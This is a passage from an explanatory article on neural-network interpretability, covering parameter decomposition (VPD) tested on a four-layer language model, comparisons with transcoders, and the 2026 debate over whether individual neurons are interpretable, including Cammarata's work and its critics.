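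SPD chooses masks at random, which would soon expose a pair like this. Random masks are less likely to reveal failures that involve many pieces. Suppose 50 pieces each raise a score by 0.1 and another 50 each lower it by 0.1. Under random masks, these contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.3. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones would move it by 5. VPD uses random masks too, but it also searches for such combinations by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks to do as much damage as possible, and then trains the subcomponents to withstand them.

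### Why narrower pieces don't help

The ablations also discourage feature splitting. Suppose the network has one mechanism for the word "by", and a decomposition replaces it with three narrow pieces for three similar contexts. Each piece produces the full output, 1, in its own context, but also produces 0.9 in the other two because the activations are similar. If the decomposition marks only one piece as important, the output is correct while the other two are off, but the masks can turn them back on, which raises the output to 2.8 instead of 1.

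Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, twice and four times their usual number of subcomponents. The number that ever became active, the sparsity and the accuracy all barely changed. Transcoders with larger dictionaries used more latents, and the team confirmed that the additional latents were splitting features instead of capturing new ones. This is good evidence that VPD avoids one kind of fragmentation that the usual sparsity penalties encourage.

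Subcomponents can also be too broad. If one reads "cat" and writes "animal", and another reads "dog" and writes "animal", their sum still has rank one, so they could be merged into a single subcomponent. VPD therefore penalises how often each subcomponent is important, and the penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency. If it grew as the frequency to the power 1.1, two subcomponents that each matter on 5% of inputs would have a total penalty of 0.074, compared with 0.079 for one merged subcomponent that matters on 10%. The penalty is therefore lower for separate subcomponents, whether or not the network treats cats and dogs as separate cases. Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident this is the best way to measure simplicity.

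### A four-layer language model in pieces

Parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that are spread over several neurons, act on features in superposition, or take up more than one dimension. It has also found induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

For a harder test, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 ever mattered, with an average of 205 mattering at each token position.

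The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents, leaving out the remainder. The last column compares each result with the original model's progress during training. A value of 11% means the decomposed model predicts only as well as the original did after 11% of its training.

| Subcomponents in use | Next-token loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
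| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |

When the model runs with only the pieces that the decomposition labels important, its loss rises by 0.24, so the correct token's probability falls by about a fifth on average. Its text still looks similar in most cases. But much of what the model learned late in training depends on the other pieces, or on the exact sizes of the important ones.

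The decomposition does worse in worst-case tests, where an adversary searches for harmful masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 when the adversary gets 20 steps and 25 when it gets 160, at which point the predictions no longer resemble the original ones. The decomposition therefore fails the requirement that any combination of unimportant pieces can be removed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable. In a network with superposition, thousands of small bits of interference normally cancel out, and a strong enough adversary could make them add up even if the decomposition were correct. So there is no agreed number of steps that a good decomposition should withstand.

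The comparison with transcoders is similarly complicated because VPD trains on the model's output, while the transcoders trained on the activations of each layer. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the model's loss less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders did, under three ways of counting units. When the team matched the objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although it depended less than the transcoders on being tested the same way it was trained.

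The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. To measure this, the team showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did well only with a cut-off on importance, because subcomponents with an importance below 0.1 are noisy.

### Attention without heads

Attribution graphs based on transcoders can't explain attention patterns, but VPD decomposes the attention matrices in the same way as the MLP matrices. Attention compares a query from the current position, with activations x, to a key from an earlier position, with activations y. Ignoring the model's adjustment for distance, each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent adds

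(V_Q · x)(U_Q · U_K)(V_K · y)

to the attention score. The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query piece, the last does the same for the earlier token and the key piece, and the middle factor depends only on the weights.

In the model's second attention layer, one query piece responds to forms of the verb "to be", and one key piece responds to words that often precede them, such as "there" and "it". Pieces like these help the model distinguish constructions such as "there is a problem" and "it is raining". Most query and key pieces have weights in all six of the layer's attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads share a computation, but they also traced three behaviours, including attention to the previous token, across several heads, so studying one head at a time would have shown only part of each behaviour.

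They also rewrote the subcomponents that the model uses to predict emoticons, and the predictions changed as planned. Because a subcomponent is part of the network's weights, a researcher can edit it directly, without first translating a latent into a change to the weights.

### Mechanisms that always run together

Parameter decomposition should be able to distinguish the two colour-and-shape networks whose activations are identical, because their later layers have different weights and VPD decomposes those weights. Unlike an end-to-end SAE, VPD also can't use a direction that only happens to produce the right output, because its pieces have to add up to the network's weights.

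A method that decomposes the weights can still divide them in the wrong places. Suppose a layer receives one number for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for square, −1 for circle). It copies both numbers, and later layers read them separately. The natural split has one piece for colour and one for shape, and the network needs both on every object. But the same matrix is also the sum of a piece with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) and a piece with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A red square, (1, 1), or a blue circle, (−1, −1), needs only the first piece, while a red circle or a blue square needs only the second. The loss favours this split because it uses half as many pieces per object and the unneeded piece has no effect, even though no later layer reads either combination of colour and shape.

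Ablation separates two mechanisms by finding inputs that need one without the other. There are none here, because every object has both a colour and a shape. A patch of red with no shape, (1, 0), would need both mixed pieces but only the colour piece from the natural split. Enough inputs like that would shift the preference to the natural split.

A subcomponent can't mix features as much as a dictionary can, since a dictionary can have a separate latent for red squares. Because a subcomponent responds linearly, its responses to a red square and a blue circle add up to the same total as its responses to a red circle and a blue square. If it responds to red squares, it also has to respond to at least one of the other combinations.

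The method also assumes that a network has separable mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, and they note that whether real networks have "ground truth" mechanisms is partly a philosophical question. The 67-million-parameter model is also tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the auxiliary network and the search for harmful masks would work as well on a model thousands of times larger.

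One alternative is to train the network so that its weights are readable. In 2025, a team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers can trace a simple behaviour, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, through a handful of units. But the constraint makes a network less capable for its size, and what it learns with so few connections may differ from what an ordinary network learns.

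### Circuits made of neurons

Subcomponents come from a second round of training, with penalties chosen by researchers. Neurons don't need this extra training, and the space of their activations has preferred axes, unlike the residual stream. The usual objection to using neurons as units is that any behaviour involves too many of them.

At the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. For this kind of comparison, a researcher estimates how much each unit contributes to a behaviour, keeps the most important units, ablates the rest and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

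faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

For example, m might be how far the model scores "are" above "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If m is 4 for the full network, 0 with every unit ablated and 3.4 for a circuit of 100 units, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.85. One basis is sparser than another if it reaches a given faithfulness with fewer units.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE latents over neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap partly by measuring the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's output, whose axes have no special meaning. On a subject–verb agreement benchmark, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

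This removes a major reason to prefer SAE latents in circuit studies despite the extra training they need and the reconstruction error they leave. But a faithfulness test that removes everything outside the circuit at once can miss components whose effects cancel out. A circuit of 100 neurons is also useful only if researchers can work out what the neurons do.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata helped create the impression that neurons are unreadable. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and started an OpenAI project in 2023 that could explain only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread this evidence.

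When he looked at the famous neuron's images again, he concluded that it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. On this reading, the cat and the car were examples of a single visual property that researchers had mislabeled.

Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. He and Chris Olah had found a car detector whose output seemed to spread into several dog-detecting neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, which would make it a feature of the activations but not of the model.

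The last layer of Inception v1, the network that contains these neurons, had almost no interpretable neurons in the early studies. Cammarata attributes this to the network's architecture. When he retrained the network with later improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, and did not combine unrelated things.

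Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect new things by building on what it already detects. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

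Under recursive generalisation, a network groups things that call for similar treatment, so the grouping is itself something the network has learned, whereas under superposition it puts features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, and the grouping has no meaning. The features in the main toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues were unrelated to one another, so the networks had nothing similar to group.

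Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the directions they read and write in the residual stream must still overlap. An MLP usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so these directions can't all be orthogonal, however clear each neuron's job is.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's figures for modern language models count neuron poles. In models such as Qwen3, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

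a = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are dot products of the stream with two learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth function close to ReLU. If g is large and positive, a has the same sign as u. The neuron adds a times its output direction w to the stream, so a positive activation moves the stream towards w and a negative one moves it away. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a pole as either sign of a neuron's activation.

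In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023 would be misleading, because the older figure comes from a different model and scoring method and counts whole neurons. Counting poles also makes neurons look cleaner, since a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at both poles.

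A later check on GPT-2 XL is fairer because it uses the same network. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of 500 neurons sampled at random from the network's 307,200 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Most of the doubt is about who decides what counts as one meaning. Better tools explain part of the increase from 1.7%, and a more generous standard may explain another part.

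Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on where he sets the threshold. Including a neuron's weak activations usually adds related topics. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks the exact score matters little compared with why things share a neuron.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection is strong because a determined researcher can find a description that fits almost any list of examples. "Things with V shapes" is convincing only because it also predicts responses to flames and fox faces, which weren't in the original puzzle.

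### Descriptions that make predictions

The technical companion paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It partly avoids the argument about meanings by looking at what neurons do in circuits. The team traces which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use the result, then groups the activations that work in the same way into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have one mode, or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

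This takes later layers into account, so it is closer to a test for features of the model than a list of texts that activate a neuron. The team also tested its written descriptions. A language model that read only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. When the researchers replaced strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

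The first of these tests is fairly easy because the comparison passages are random. A description as rough as "the western United States" would separate most passages about Colorado from them. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this focus by showing that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%.

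*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports them with evidence from a different model and method. It examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts share only the answer, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. But it makes sense for them to share a neuron, because the training objective rewards predicting the right next token. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

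Some evidence favours principal components over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the two in AlexNet, an early image model. The most important components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than Inception v1, so Cammarata could attribute this to its architecture as well. Still, it shows that training acting on neurons doesn't guarantee they will be clean.

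### From one neuron to a whole computation

Neurons can show distinctions that aren't visible in the activations at a single layer. In the two colour-and-shape networks, a researcher could find neurons in the next layer that respond to red in one network, and neurons that respond only to red squares in the other.

But knowing what each neuron does is different from knowing what they compute together. In the layer that approximates x², every neuron has a simple description, such as "fires when x is above 3", but none represents x². In a milder case, Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A list of neurons also leaves out attention, which performed much of the computation in the character-counting example.

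Nanda's worry about completeness extends to combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times explains that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but have a role in a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Describing each neuron on ordinary text wouldn't reveal such a combination. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point about the choice of prompts, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models will do in untested situations.

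Combinations also get harder to check as models grow. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the 2.9% that Tigges and colleagues reported. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token. A full account of a single prediction therefore becomes much longer, even if each neuron has a clear description.
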